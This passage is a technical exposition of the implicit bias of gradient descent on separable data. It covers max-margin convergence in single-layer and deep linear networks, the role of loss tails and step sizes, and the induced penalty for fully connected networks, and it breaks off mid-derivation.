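# Gradient descent and maximum-margin directions in deep linear networks

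## Separable data, margins and convergence in direction

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear activation functions. It has several layers of weights, each a linear map, so the whole network computes a linear function that a single layer could also compute. But gradient descent adjusts the individual layers, not their product. When many linear functions solve a classification problem without error, the arrangement of the layers can determine which one training approaches. A preference like this, which is not part of the training objective, is called implicit bias.

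Work on this question began with single-layer models. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on such models approaches the direction of the hard-margin support vector machine, the classifier whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, then studied networks with more layers.

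### A loss with no minimiser

The data are N training examples. Each consists of an input x_n, a vector of D numbers, and a label y_n that equals +1 or −1. A linear predictor β is also a vector of D numbers; its output on x is the inner product ⟨β, x⟩, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. The product y_n⟨β, x_n⟩ is therefore positive exactly when β classifies example n correctly. Training minimises a sum of penalties on these products,

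L(β) = Σ_n ℓ(y_n⟨β, x_n⟩),

where ℓ(u) is either the exponential loss exp(−u) or the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−u)). For large u the two almost coincide (at u = 10 both are about 0.000045), and it is this shared exponential tail that the theorems on direction use. Losses with a polynomial tail can lead to a different bias, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes.

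This set-up has no intercept. Appending a constant 1 to every input lets the extra entry of β act as one, but Soudry and colleagues point out that the max-margin problem then penalises the intercept too, unlike the usual support vector machine.

The data are separable if some β makes all N products positive. Scaling up such a β without bound increases every product in proportion, so the loss tends to zero. Each term of the sum is strictly positive at any finite β, so the loss never attains its infimum of 0.

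Soudry and colleagues give a short argument that gradient descent on separable data sends β to infinity. For any separator β*, the inner product of β* with the gradient of L at β is Σ_n ℓ′(y_n⟨β, x_n⟩) · y_n⟨β*, x_n⟩. The slope ℓ′ is negative everywhere and the second factor is positive for every n, so the sum is negative and the gradient is nonzero at every finite β. But gradient descent with a small enough step on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, which requires every product y_n⟨β, x_n⟩ to grow without bound.

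In underdetermined linear regression, the zero-loss solutions have finite norm and training can reach them, so one can ask which of them it selects. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, contrasts this with separable data, where the meaningful object is the asymptotic direction. A sequence of predictors β converges in direction if β/‖β‖ has a limit, even though ‖β‖ goes to infinity. The direction is enough to determine a classifier's predictions, since rescaling β by a positive number does not change any predicted class.

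### Margins and support vectors

For example, let x₁ = (2, 1) with label +1 and x₂ = (−4, −1) with label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives (2, 1) and (4, 1), and a linear predictor β separates the data if its inner product with both is positive. The predictor (2, 1) separates the data, with products 5 and 9 and an exponential loss of about 0.007. Doubling it reduces the loss to about 0.000045. The predictor (3, 0) also separates the data, with products 6 and 12. The loss of any separator approaches zero as the separator is scaled up, so a vanishing loss does not by itself determine the predictor's direction.

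The margin of β is the smallest of the products y_n⟨β, x_n⟩. Since it scales with β, a comparison between directions needs the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by ‖β‖. Geometrically this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. In the example it equals √5 ≈ 2.24 in the direction (2, 1) and 2 in the direction (1, 0). The ℓ2 max-margin direction is the one with the largest normalised margin, and the usual way to find it is to solve

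minimise ‖β‖² subject to y_n⟨β, x_n⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

Minimising the norm is equivalent here to maximising the normalised margin. Dividing any separator β with margin m by m gives a vector with margin 1 and norm ‖β‖/m, which is the reciprocal of the normalised margin. The shortest vector that meets the constraints therefore points in the direction of largest normalised margin. For the two-point example, the solution is (0.4, 0.2), whose product with the first training point is 1 and with the second is 1.8. The support vectors are the points that attain the smallest margin at the max-margin predictor, so x₁ is the only one in this example.

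One can recognise the solution by the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. Besides meeting the constraints, β must satisfy

β = Σ_n α_n y_n x_n, with every α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 wherever y_n⟨β, x_n⟩ > 1.

The max-margin predictor is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. In the example, (0.4, 0.2) = 0.2 · (2, 1). A point that satisfies these conditions is a KKT point. The problem above is convex, so a KKT point is its global optimum. Deep networks produce non-convex problems, where a KKT point may not be a global optimum. Vardi compares reaching a KKT point there to reaching a point where an ordinary function has zero gradient, which need not even be a local minimum.

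If the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions may fit the training set, and some of them generalise badly. Standard bounds from learning theory guarantee good generalisation for predictors with a large margin, so a proof that training finds the max-margin direction partly explains why the trained predictor generalises.

### From one vector to many layers

A deep linear network of depth L has weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and computes

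f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁ x.

With a single output, W_L is a row vector, and so is the product of all the weight matrices. The entries of this product form the linear predictor β. We write w for all the weights together and P(w) for the β they produce, and call the map P the parameterisation. The space of weights is called parameter space, and the space of predictors is called predictor space. Their dimensions can differ greatly. For example, a fully connected network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units has 5,050 weights, but its predictor has 100 entries.

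Architectures differ in the weight matrices they allow. In a fully connected network, every entry can vary freely. In a diagonal network, every matrix before the last layer is diagonal, so the network processes each input coordinate separately until the output sums the results. A convolutional network slides one filter along the input, so entries repeat within a matrix.

These networks can be drawn as graphs with a weight on each edge. The output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes its input value times the weights along it. Every path has the same number of edges, L, so multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c to the power L. For example, doubling every weight of a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. A function with this property is homogeneous of degree L. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes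 the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use the same definition for networks with certain nonlinear activations. A network loses this property if it has a skip connection, which lets a signal bypass a layer, because its paths then differ in length. In W₂W₁x + Vx, some paths carry two weights and others carry one.

Homogeneity is what gives the number 1 in the margin constraint its harmlessness. The max-margin problem in parameter space is

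minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_n⟨P(w), x_n⟩ ≥ 1 for every n,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Replace the 1 by some other positive number γ. In a homogeneous network this merely rescales the solutions by γ to the power 1/L, and their directions stay put. Without homogeneity, as Gunasekar and colleagues observe, different thresholds can select different separators, and there is no single max-margin direction for training to approach.

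In parameter space, the normalised margin is therefore the margin divided by ‖w‖ to the power L. The weights that maximise it need not produce the β with the largest ℓ2 margin, because some predictors require weights of larger norm than others, a difference measured by the induced penalty R(β). Gunasekar and colleagues show that the global optima of the parameter-space problem match those of the corresponding problem in predictor space. They warn that the same need not hold for KKT points, because weights can satisfy the first-order conditions in parameter space while the β they produce fails to satisfy those in predictor space.

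### The same functions, different classifiers

Gradient descent on the weights takes the steps

w(t+1) = w(t) − η_t ∇L(P(w(t))),

with step size η_t and the gradient taken with respect to w. Many proofs replace it by gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which w follows the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(P(w)). The loss then falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it can never rise. Discrete steps offer no such assurance unless they are small enough, and Ji and Telgarsky have to shrink theirs as the weights grow.

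Fully connected networks of any depth can produce every vector β, even with one unit per hidden layer, because they have a single output. Diagonal networks can too, as can convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the input. Minimising the loss over the weights of any of these networks is therefore equivalent to minimising it over β directly, with the same infimum. But Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent converges to the ℓ2 max-margin direction in fully connected networks of every depth, whereas in full-width convolutional networks it tends towards predictors with few active frequencies, and more strongly so as depth increases. Both findings rest on assumptions about convergence.

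The reason that equivalent problems can have different outcomes lies in the chain rule. The gradient with respect to the weights is the gradient with respect to β multiplied by the derivative of P, and this extra factor depends on where the weights currently are. A two-layer diagonal network has β_i = u_i v_i for each coordinate i. Under gradient flow u_i changes at the rate −v_i ∂L/∂β_i and v_i at the rate −u_i ∂L/∂β_i, so that

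dβ_i/dt = −(u_i² + v_i²) ∂L/∂β_i.

A single layer would give dβ_i/dt = −∂L/∂β_i. The additional factor makes coordinates with large weights move faster, so a coordinate that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. On the two-point data set above, a single layer ends in the direction (2, 1), while the two-layer diagonal network, from almost any start, ends in the direction (1, 0), which gives the second coordinate zero weight. The two-layer network has minimised the sum of absolute values instead of the Euclidean norm. This sum is 0.5 for the predictor (0.5, 0) and 0.6 for (0.4, 0.2).

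The algorithm can have a similar effect. Coordinate descent, which changes one entry of β at a time, maximises the margin relative to that same sum of absolute values even with a single layer. Comparisons between architectures therefore hold the algorithm fixed.

### What linear networks can and cannot stand in for

Deep linear networks are useful as a model of depth. *Make Haste Slowly*, a 2025 review of the linear theory, argues that hidden layers leave the set of possible functions unchanged but alter the learning dynamics and make the optimisation problem non-convex, so any difference from the one-layer case must come from depth. The equations are also unusually tractable. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare a linear model with a two-layer diagonal network on a regression task. Each entry of the linear model begins to approach its target immediately. In the diagonal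 network, small initial weights slow each other's growth, so an entry stays near zero for a while and then rises abruptly, much as larger networks can show long plateaus followed by sudden drops in loss. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe other behaviours that remain when the nonlinearities are removed, including a strong dependence on the initial weights.

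Restricting the analysis to linear networks leaves out a great deal. They cannot represent a curved decision boundary, which is why practitioners do not use them, and Nam and colleagues concede that explaining some phenomena may require nonlinear activations. Simon and colleagues consider solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights an important frontier, with no unified framework so far. The linear results are best read as evidence that parameterisation alone can change what gradient descent learns. How much of a practical network's behaviour comes from its parameterisation is a separate, empirical question.

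### Whether the loss reaches zero, and where the predictor goes

For a single layer trained on separable data, the proof that the loss goes to zero relies on the gradient never being zero. This argument fails with two or more layers, because the gradient with respect to each layer contains the product of the others. If all the weights are zero, the gradient is also zero, and gradient descent stays at that point.

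Training can also get stuck from a less obvious start. Ji and Telgarsky consider a two-layer network with one input and one output, whose weights multiply out to the inner product of two vectors w₁ and w₂, and the loss exp(−⟨w₁, w₂⟩). If w₂ = −w₁ at the start, this remains true throughout training, so the loss always equals exp(‖w₁‖²) and cannot fall below 1. Under gradient flow both vectors shrink towards zero, and the network ends up no better than one that always outputs zero. To exclude such cases, Ji and Telgarsky require a start at which the gradient is not zero and the loss is no higher than that of the zero predictor, and they prove that the loss then tends to zero. Setting the first layer to zero meets both conditions if the remaining layers have a non-zero product.

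Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss tends to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a separator with positive margin, and that the gradients with respect to β also converge in direction. They then derive the limit direction of the weights. This approach lets them treat many architectures at once, but it leaves open whether training meets the conditions. Convergence in direction is not guaranteed in general, since Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction of the weights circles for ever under gradient flow.

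A theorem about the infinite-time limit may also be of little use for describing a network when training stops. Vardi describes an analysis of certain diagonal networks in which training stops at a small fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the initial weights are large relative to that loss, the predictor at that point reflects the ℓ2 norm and does not yet show the preference for sparse predictors that governs the limit.

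## One layer: gradient descent on a linear classifier

For a single layer, convergence does not have to be assumed. Gradient descent acts on β directly, and Soudry and colleagues prove both that the loss tends to zero and that β converges in direction. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The data are separable.
- The loss ℓ is positive and decreases to zero, and its slope changes at a rate of at most some constant b. For the logistic loss, b = 1/4.
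- The slope has an exponential tail. After rescaling, this means that for large u, −ℓ′(u) lies between (1 − e^(−μu))e^(−u) and (1 + e^(−μu))e^(−u) for some positive μ.

The step size η is fixed and smaller than 2/(bσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs. From any starting point, the predictor after t steps is then

β(t) = β̂ log t + ρ(t),

where β̂ is the solution of the max-margin problem. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, so β(t)/‖β(t)‖ tends to β̂/‖β̂‖. For almost all data sets ρ(t) stays bounded. The exceptions have measure zero, and inputs drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one.

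The exponential loss violates the second condition because its slope is unbounded for negative u, but the argument still holds if the step size is below 1/L(β(0)). The loss need not be convex. Unlike in regression, neither the starting point nor the step size affects the limit direction. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) recall in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that with a squared loss and more unknowns than examples, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. On separable data, the starting point can affect only ρ(t), which becomes negligible relative to log t.

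### Why the support vectors decide the direction

Write z_n = y_n x_n for the signed data points. With the exponential loss, each step adds

η Σ_n exp(−⟨β, z_n⟩) z_n

to β, so a point's weight in the update falls exponentially with its product. Suppose that β is close to β̂ log t. A point whose product with β̂ is m then has weight exp(−m log t) = t^(−m). Support vectors have m = 1 and weight 1/t, and every other point has a larger m.

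In the two-point example of the previous section, β̂ has inner product 1 with the first signed point and 1.8 with the second, so their weights shrink like 1/t and t^(−1.8). After a million steps, the second point's weight is about 63,000 times smaller than the first's. The sum of 1/t over the steps grows like log t, while the sum of t^(−1.8) is finite, so the first point's contribution to β grows without bound and the second's stays bounded.

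The logarithmic growth and the max-margin direction both follow from the same calculation. If β ≈ g(t)β̂, the support vectors have weights proportional to e^(−g), so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g) and is therefore log t plus a constant. All lasting growth comes from positive multiples of support vectors, so the limit direction is a non-negative combination of them, which is the KKT condition that identifies the max-margin predictor.

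This sketch assumes that the direction has a limit. The proof instead substitutes β̂ log t + ρ(t) into the update and tracks ρ. Between steps t and t + 1, β̂ log t grows by about β̂/t, which cancels the leading part of the gradient. The remainder changes the length of ρ by at most a constant times t^(−ν) with ν > 1, so these changes have a finite sum.

The cancellation is incomplete when a support vector has a multiplier of zero in the KKT conditions. For example, the signed points (1, 0) and (1, 1) give β̂ = (1, 0). Both are support vectors because their inner product with β̂ is 1, but the second has a multiplier of zero because β̂ is a multiple of the first alone. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, β₁ grows like log t, and β₂ grows at a rate of about e^(−β₂)/t, so β₂ is roughly log log t. The remainder is unbounded, but it is small compared with log t, so the direction still converges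 to (1, 0). Moving the second point to (0.99, 1) gives it a positive multiplier, which makes the remainder bounded again.

### A worked example

Let the signed points be (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) once, with the exponential loss and gradient flow from zero. The loss is 2e^(−β₁) + e^(−β₂), so the two coordinates evolve separately:

dβ₁/dt = 2e^(−β₁) and dβ₂/dt = e^(−β₂),

with the solution β(t) = (log(2t + 1), log(t + 1)).

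The max-margin vector is β̂ = (1, 1), the shortest vector with both entries at least 1. Repeating a point does not change this vector. The difference β(t) − β̂ log t tends to (log 2, 0), or about (0.69, 0), which is the only lasting effect of the repetition.

| t | Loss | β₁/β₂ | Angle from (1, 1) | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1.10 | 2.7° | 0.673 |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 | 1.4° | 0.690 |
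| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.025 | 0.7° | 0.698 |
| limit | 0 | 1 | 0° | 0.707 |

At training time t, the loss is about 2/t, but the ratio of the coordinates is about 1 + (log 2)/(log t), so halving the error in direction requires squaring the training time. The ratio falls to 1.01 only at t = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, when the loss is of order 10⁻³⁰.

Soudry and colleagues prove the same rates in general. The loss falls as 1/t, and the normalised margin approaches its maximum as 1/log t. The distance between β/‖β‖ and its limit also shrinks as 1/log t for almost all data sets, and as (log log t)/(log t) at worst. A simple construction shows that these rates cannot be improved, except possibly for the log log t factor. A near-zero loss is therefore poor evidence that the direction has converged.

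The loss on held-out data can also be misleading. If the max-margin predictor misclassifies even one validation example, the logistic loss on that example grows like log t as the norm of β grows. The validation loss then rises even while the direction improves. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The theorem does not cover this network because it is nonlinear. The drop in error is also small. Most of the improvement from the 12.4% error after 50 passes came while the network was still learning to classify the last few per cent of its training images.

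### Which losses lead to the maximum margin

The mechanism requires the weights of non-support vectors to become negligible, which depends on how fast the slope of the loss decays. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that an exponential tail is sufficient but not necessary. A tail also suffices if −ℓ′(u) eventually falls below u^(−M) for every M and meets technical conditions that rule out oscillation. This general result assumes that the loss tends to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. For a single layer and slopes that behave like exp(−u^ν) with ν above 0.25, the result holds for almost all data sets without these assumptions.

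If the loss has a polynomial tail, gradient descent may not converge to the max-margin direction. Nacson and colleagues give an example with a loss equal to 1/u for u > 1 and signed points (1, 0) and (0, 2). The max-margin vector is (1, 0.5), for which β₁/β₂ = 2. Under gradient flow, β₁³ ≈ 3t and β₂³ ≈ 1.5t, so β₁/β₂ tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The normalised margin in that direction is 0.78, compared with the maximum of 0.89.

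The flow can keep moving along (1, 0.5) only if the slope of the loss is four times as steep at the first point as at the second. With the exponential loss, this happens when the second product exceeds the first by log 4, a difference that becomes negligible relative to the products as they grow. With the loss 1/u, whose slope is −1/u², the second product would have to remain twice the first. But the two products are equal in the max-margin direction, so the flow cannot converge to it.

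Nacson and colleagues find that, with a fixed step size, no tail in the family they study gives a better general rate for the margin than 1/log t, which the exponential tail attains. Slopes like exp(−u^ν) with ν between 0.25 and 1 have the same rate but worse constants, and lighter tails can be slower on some data sets. They call the result somewhat surprising and have no intuitive explanation for it.

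Changing the step size helps much more. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the loss, and dividing it by the loss compensates for this. Under gradient flow, dividing by the loss changes only how fast β moves along its path. In the worked example, the rescaled flow needs 56 units of time to reach the point that the original flow reaches at t = 10¹². For discrete steps with the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues prove that, on every separable data set, steps of size 1/√(t+1) times the rescaled gradient bring the margin to within order (log t)/√t of its maximum.

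### Data that are not separable

If no predictor classifies every example correctly, β may still go to infinity. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, divide any data set into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some vector has a positive product with its signed point and a nonnegative product with every other signed point. If a vector classifies one of the remaining examples correctly, it misclassifies another of them. The signed points of these remaining examples span a subspace S, and within S their total loss has a unique finite minimiser v̄.

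Gradient descent from zero then follows a ray v̄ + rū, with r growing without bound. The unit vector ū is the direction perpendicular to S that has the largest margin on the separable part of the data. When all the data are separable, S contains only the zero vector, so ū is the ordinary max-margin direction. When the separable part is empty, β converges to v̄ and standard convex optimisation theory applies.

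Suppose the input (0, 1) occurs three times, twice with label +1 and once with label −1, and (1, 0) occurs once with label +1. Only the last example is in the separable part. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, β₁ = log(t + 1) grows without bound, while β₂ tends to (log 2)/2 ≈ 0.35, the minimiser of 2e^(−β₂) + e^(β₂). With the logistic loss, β₂ would tend to log 2 ≈ 0.69. The limiting direction is (1, 0) in both cases, but the limit of β₂ depends on the whole shape of the loss, not only on its tail.

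The offset converges much faster than the direction. For step size 1/√(t+1), Ji and Telgarsky bound the squared distance to v̄ by order (log t)²/√t and the squared error in direction by order (log log t)/(log t).

### Large and adaptive steps

Classical analyses use step sizes small enough that the loss falls at every step. Recent work on logistic regression drops this restriction and finds much faster convergence rates, mostly for the loss. Below, the inputs have length at most 1, γ is the largest achievable normalised margin, the loss is an average over the N examples, and training starts from zero. With a small constant step size, gradient descent then reaches loss ε in about 1/(γ²ε) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

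Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, adapt the step size to the current loss L(β). For the exponential loss, they use a step size of η/L(β), where η can be arbitrarily large. After 1/γ² steps, the average of all the iterates has a loss of at most exp(−γ²η/4). Reaching a lower target loss ε therefore requires a larger η but no additional steps. However, the loss may rise along the way. For one family of two-point data sets, they show that with any η that prevents such rises, reaching a loss of ε takes at least on the order of log(1/ε) steps.

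They also construct data sets on which every first-order batch method, meaning one that moves only along gradients of the full training loss, needs on the order of 1/γ² steps just to find a separator. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, state this lower bound for a data set of fixed size N as the smaller of log N and 1/γ², so it matches the 1/γ² upper bound only when N is exponentially large in 1/γ².

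With a large constant step η, training has two phases. The loss oscillates until it falls to about 1/η, then decreases steadily at a rate of about 1/(ηt). A larger step speeds up the second phase but can prolong the first. In 2024 Wu and colleagues bounded the length of the first phase by a multiple of η, which gives loss ε in about 1/(γ²√ε) steps. For two-dimensional data, Crawshaw and Liu prove that the first phase lasts at most on the order of N/γ + log(1/γ)/γ² steps, however large η is, and they give a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. In their proof, the region of low loss widens in proportion to the distance travelled in the max-margin direction, so β can miss it only by jumping across. Each jump multiplies the component of β in that direction by at least 1 + γ², so the jumping cannot last long.

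In higher dimensions, β can miss the region in more ways. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that, for small enough ε, gradient descent with constant step size η = 1/ε reaches loss ε within order (log(1/ε))^p steps in any dimension. The exponent p depends on the margin and the rank of the data, and can be large when the margin is small. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) shows that, for fixed N and a sufficiently small margin, the worst-case length of the first phase grows as (log η)^(min(N − 2, D − 2)), where D is the dimension of the inputs. This disproves Crawshaw and Liu's conjecture that the length is independent of η in every dimension. The length grows with η because the weight of some points in the gradient becomes negligible and later becomes large again,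 which can happen repeatedly.

These four papers bound the loss or the time until it decreases steadily, but a small loss does not imply a good direction. For the adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues, the loss bound guarantees only a small fraction of the best possible margin. With the exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1, the gradient's length is at most the loss, so no step is longer than η. After 1/γ² steps, the averaged predictor has length at most η/(2γ²), and for large η the loss bound makes each of its products at least about γ²η/4. Dividing the second bound by the first gives a guaranteed normalised margin of only γ⁴/2. For γ = 0.1, this is 0.00005, while the best possible value is 0.1.

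Results on direction are weaker for large steps. Gong and Li cite a 2023 proof by Wu and colleagues that gradient descent on the logistic loss still maximises the margin in the limit with any constant step, provided the data are non-degenerate. The constants in that proof grow exponentially with η. For the exponential loss, Zhang and colleagues note that gradient descent with a large constant step does not converge on some separable datasets.

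### Coordinate descent and the ℓ1 margin

The Euclidean norm in these results comes from gradient descent, not from the linear model. Gunasekar and colleagues study steepest descent, in which each update v minimises ⟨∇L, v⟩ + ½‖v‖² for a given norm. The Euclidean norm yields gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, yields coordinate descent, which changes only the entry whose partial derivative is largest in magnitude. For the exponential loss and sufficiently small steps, steepest descent converges to the direction with the largest margin relative to its own norm, so coordinate descent maximises the ℓ1 margin. With the signed points (2, 1) and (4, 1), the derivative with respect to β₁ is always at least twice the derivative with respect to β₂ in magnitude. Coordinate descent from zero therefore never changes β₂ and moves in the direction (1, 0). The margin divided by the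 ℓ1 norm is 2 in that direction and 5/3 in the direction (2, 1), which gradient descent approaches.

This bias was known in boosting before it was studied in gradient descent. AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss. Its standard steps can miss the maximum ℓ1 margin, but Telgarsky (2013) proves in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* that multiplying the steps by a small constant brings the margin close to that maximum. For one step rule and a factor of 0.1, the limiting margin is guaranteed to be at least 95% of the maximum. With other methods, the type of margin being maximised can change during training. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) prove in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that the optimiser Adam can first nearly maximise the margin relative to the largest absolute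 entry of β, and approach the Euclidean maximum only much later.

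## Fully connected networks: why depth leaves the preferred norm unchanged

Adding fully connected layers to a linear network with a single output does not change the norm that defines the margin, whereas replacing gradient descent with coordinate descent does. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about convergence, the limit direction of the linear predictor under gradient descent is still the ℓ2 max-margin direction.

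The equations of motion do not make this obvious. In a two-layer network, gradient flow changes β at the rate

dβ/dt = −(W₁ᵀW₁ + ‖W₂‖² I) ∇L(β),

where I is the identity matrix. A single layer would give −∇L(β). The matrix in brackets stretches the gradient most along the directions in which the first layer is already large, so β generally follows a different path from a single-layer predictor. The theorem concerns only where the path leads.

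Theorem 1 of Gunasekar and colleagues covers fully connected networks of any depth L, trained on the exponential loss with any bounded sequence of step sizes. For almost all separable data sets and almost all initial weights, β/‖β‖ tends to the ℓ2 max-margin direction if three things happen during training:

1. The loss tends to zero.
2. The weights converge in direction, and the predictor that this limit produces separates the data with a positive margin.
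3. The gradients of the loss with respect to β converge in direction.

The authors expect the result to extend to the logistic loss, which has the same tail. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

### What the assumptions exclude

The first assumption excludes runs that get stuck, such as one that starts with all weights at zero. It also explains why the theorem can allow any bounded step sizes, because the theorem does not apply if the steps are so large that the loss fails to vanish. Gunasekar and colleagues wanted to separate which solution gradient descent selects from whether it reaches one at all. On the second question, they cite earlier proofs that, with enough parameters, every local minimum of a linear network is a global one. Those proofs do not settle whether gradient descent reaches a solution on separable data, where no finite minimum exists. Ji and Telgarsky make a similar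 point about a theorem that gradient descent almost surely avoids saddle points. That theorem shows convergence to a local minimum only if the weights converge, and here they go to infinity.

The second assumption excludes weights whose direction never settles. It also requires a positive margin, which is a real restriction because a vanishing loss only forces each product ⟨β, y_n x_n⟩ to grow without bound, and one product may grow far more slowly than another. For example, let the signed points be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let β = (s, √s). As s goes to infinity, the loss tends to zero, but the direction of β tends to (1, 0), which has margin zero on the second point. Something similar can happen between layers. If a two-layer network has one weight per layer, equal to s and √s, the product of the weights goes to infinity, but the normalised pair tends to (1, 0), whose product is zero. These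 sequences are only illustrations. Gradient descent is not known to produce them, and the assumption removes the need to prove that it never does.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend. Let r = Σ_n exp(−⟨β, z_n⟩) z_n be the negative gradient with respect to β, where the z_n are again the signed data points. The relative weights in this sum depend on the differences between the products ⟨β, z_n⟩, but the direction of β depends on their ratios. A difference can therefore change the direction of r while having a negligible effect on the direction of β. For example, take the same two signed points and let β = (s + sin s, s). As s grows, the direction of β converges to that of (1, 1). But the ratio of the two weights in r is exp(−sin s), which oscillates between 0.37 and 2.7, so the direction of r keeps oscillating between about 20° and 70° from the first axis. The third assumption rules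 out this behaviour, which the second allows.

In their paper on optimisation geometry, Gunasekar and colleagues use the same assumption for matrix factorisation. They acknowledge that a limit direction has to exist before anyone can characterise it, but that convergence of the gradients is an additional condition, which they hoped to relax. In the version of their linear-network paper submitted for review, they assumed that the weight updates converge in direction, and one reviewer objected that they never discussed when this holds in practice. Ji and Telgarsky, who prove their result for fully connected networks without the assumption, call it hard to interpret and justify.

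### The margin problem for the weights

Before turning to β, Gunasekar and colleagues prove a more general result about the weights. Their Theorem 4 applies to every model in which β = P(w) for a homogeneous polynomial P, which includes diagonal and convolutional networks as well as fully connected ones. Under the same three assumptions, the limit direction of the weights is a positive multiple of a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem, which minimises ‖w‖² subject to ⟨P(w), z_n⟩ ≥ 1 for every n. Training contains no penalty on the size of the weights, yet the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for having the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1. To write these conditions down, let J(w) be the matrix of partial derivatives of P, with one row for each weight and one column for each entry of β. Besides meeting the constraints, a KKT point satisfies

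w = J(w) q, with q = Σ_n α_n z_n, every α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 wherever ⟨P(w), z_n⟩ > 1.

For a single layer, P(w) = w and J is the identity matrix, so the condition reduces to the one for the support vector machine.

By the chain rule, step t adds η_t J(w) r to the weights, where r is the negative gradient defined above. This update already resembles the KKT condition. The proof still has to show that r becomes a combination of support vectors, that J(w) converges up to scale, and that the accumulated updates determine the direction of w.

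The exponential tail takes care of r, through a lemma that Gunasekar and colleagues had proved in the paper on optimisation geometry. Let β̄ be the limit direction of β, let m be the smallest of the products ⟨β̄, z_n⟩, and let m′ be the next smallest value. The weight of point n in r is roughly exp(−⟨β̄, z_n⟩‖β‖). The approximation can be wrong by a large factor, but the logarithm of that factor is small compared with ‖β‖. The lemma therefore bounds the total contribution of the non-support vectors, relative to that of the support vectors, by a constant times

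exp(−(m′ − m)‖β‖/2),

which tends to zero. Hence r converges in direction to some q̄ that combines only support vectors, with non-negative coefficients. This step would fail for a polynomial tail, such as that of the loss 1/u.

The support vectors also must not cancel one another. Gunasekar and colleagues rule out cancellation by showing that the support vectors are linearly independent for almost all data sets, which is where the proof uses that qualification. Positivity alone also prevents cancellation, because every support vector has the same positive inner product m with β̄. Gunasekar and colleagues expect that the theorem can be extended to all separable data sets.

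Homogeneity takes care of J. Since P has degree L, its partial derivatives have degree L − 1. If w̄ is the limit direction of the weights, J(w) is therefore close to ‖w‖^(L−1) J(w̄) once the weights are large. Combining the two limits, each update has the form

c_t (J(w̄) q̄ + error),

where c_t is a positive number and the error tends to zero. The weights go to infinity, so the sum of the c_t must diverge. The starting point and the accumulated errors then become negligible relative to this sum, and w̄ has to be a positive multiple of J(w̄) q̄.

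This conclusion would fail if J(w̄) q̄ were zero, since the errors could then decide the direction. Euler's identity for homogeneous functions excludes that case:

⟨w̄, J(w̄) q̄⟩ = L ⟨P(w̄), q̄⟩.

The right-hand side is positive because P(w̄) has a positive margin by the second assumption and q̄ is a non-negative combination of support vectors. The last step is to scale w̄ so that its smallest margin is 1. In a homogeneous model, this multiplies every coefficient α_n by the same positive factor, so the KKT conditions still hold.

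### The induced penalty

Theorem 4 describes the weights, but a classifier's predictions depend only on β. To translate between them, Gunasekar and colleagues define the induced penalty

R(β) = the smallest value of ‖w‖² among all weights with P(w) = β.

Minimising ‖w‖² subject to the margin constraints amounts to choosing a β that meets the constraints and then finding the cheapest weights that produce it. Its global optima therefore correspond to those of

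minimise R(β) subject to ⟨β, z_n⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

The data appear only in the constraints and the architecture only in R.

For a fully connected network with one output, two inequalities give R. Write ‖W_l‖ for the Frobenius norm of layer l, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, so

‖β‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖.

Raising both sides to the power 2/L turns the right-hand side into the geometric mean of the L numbers ‖W_l‖². A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, which here is ‖w‖²/L. Hence

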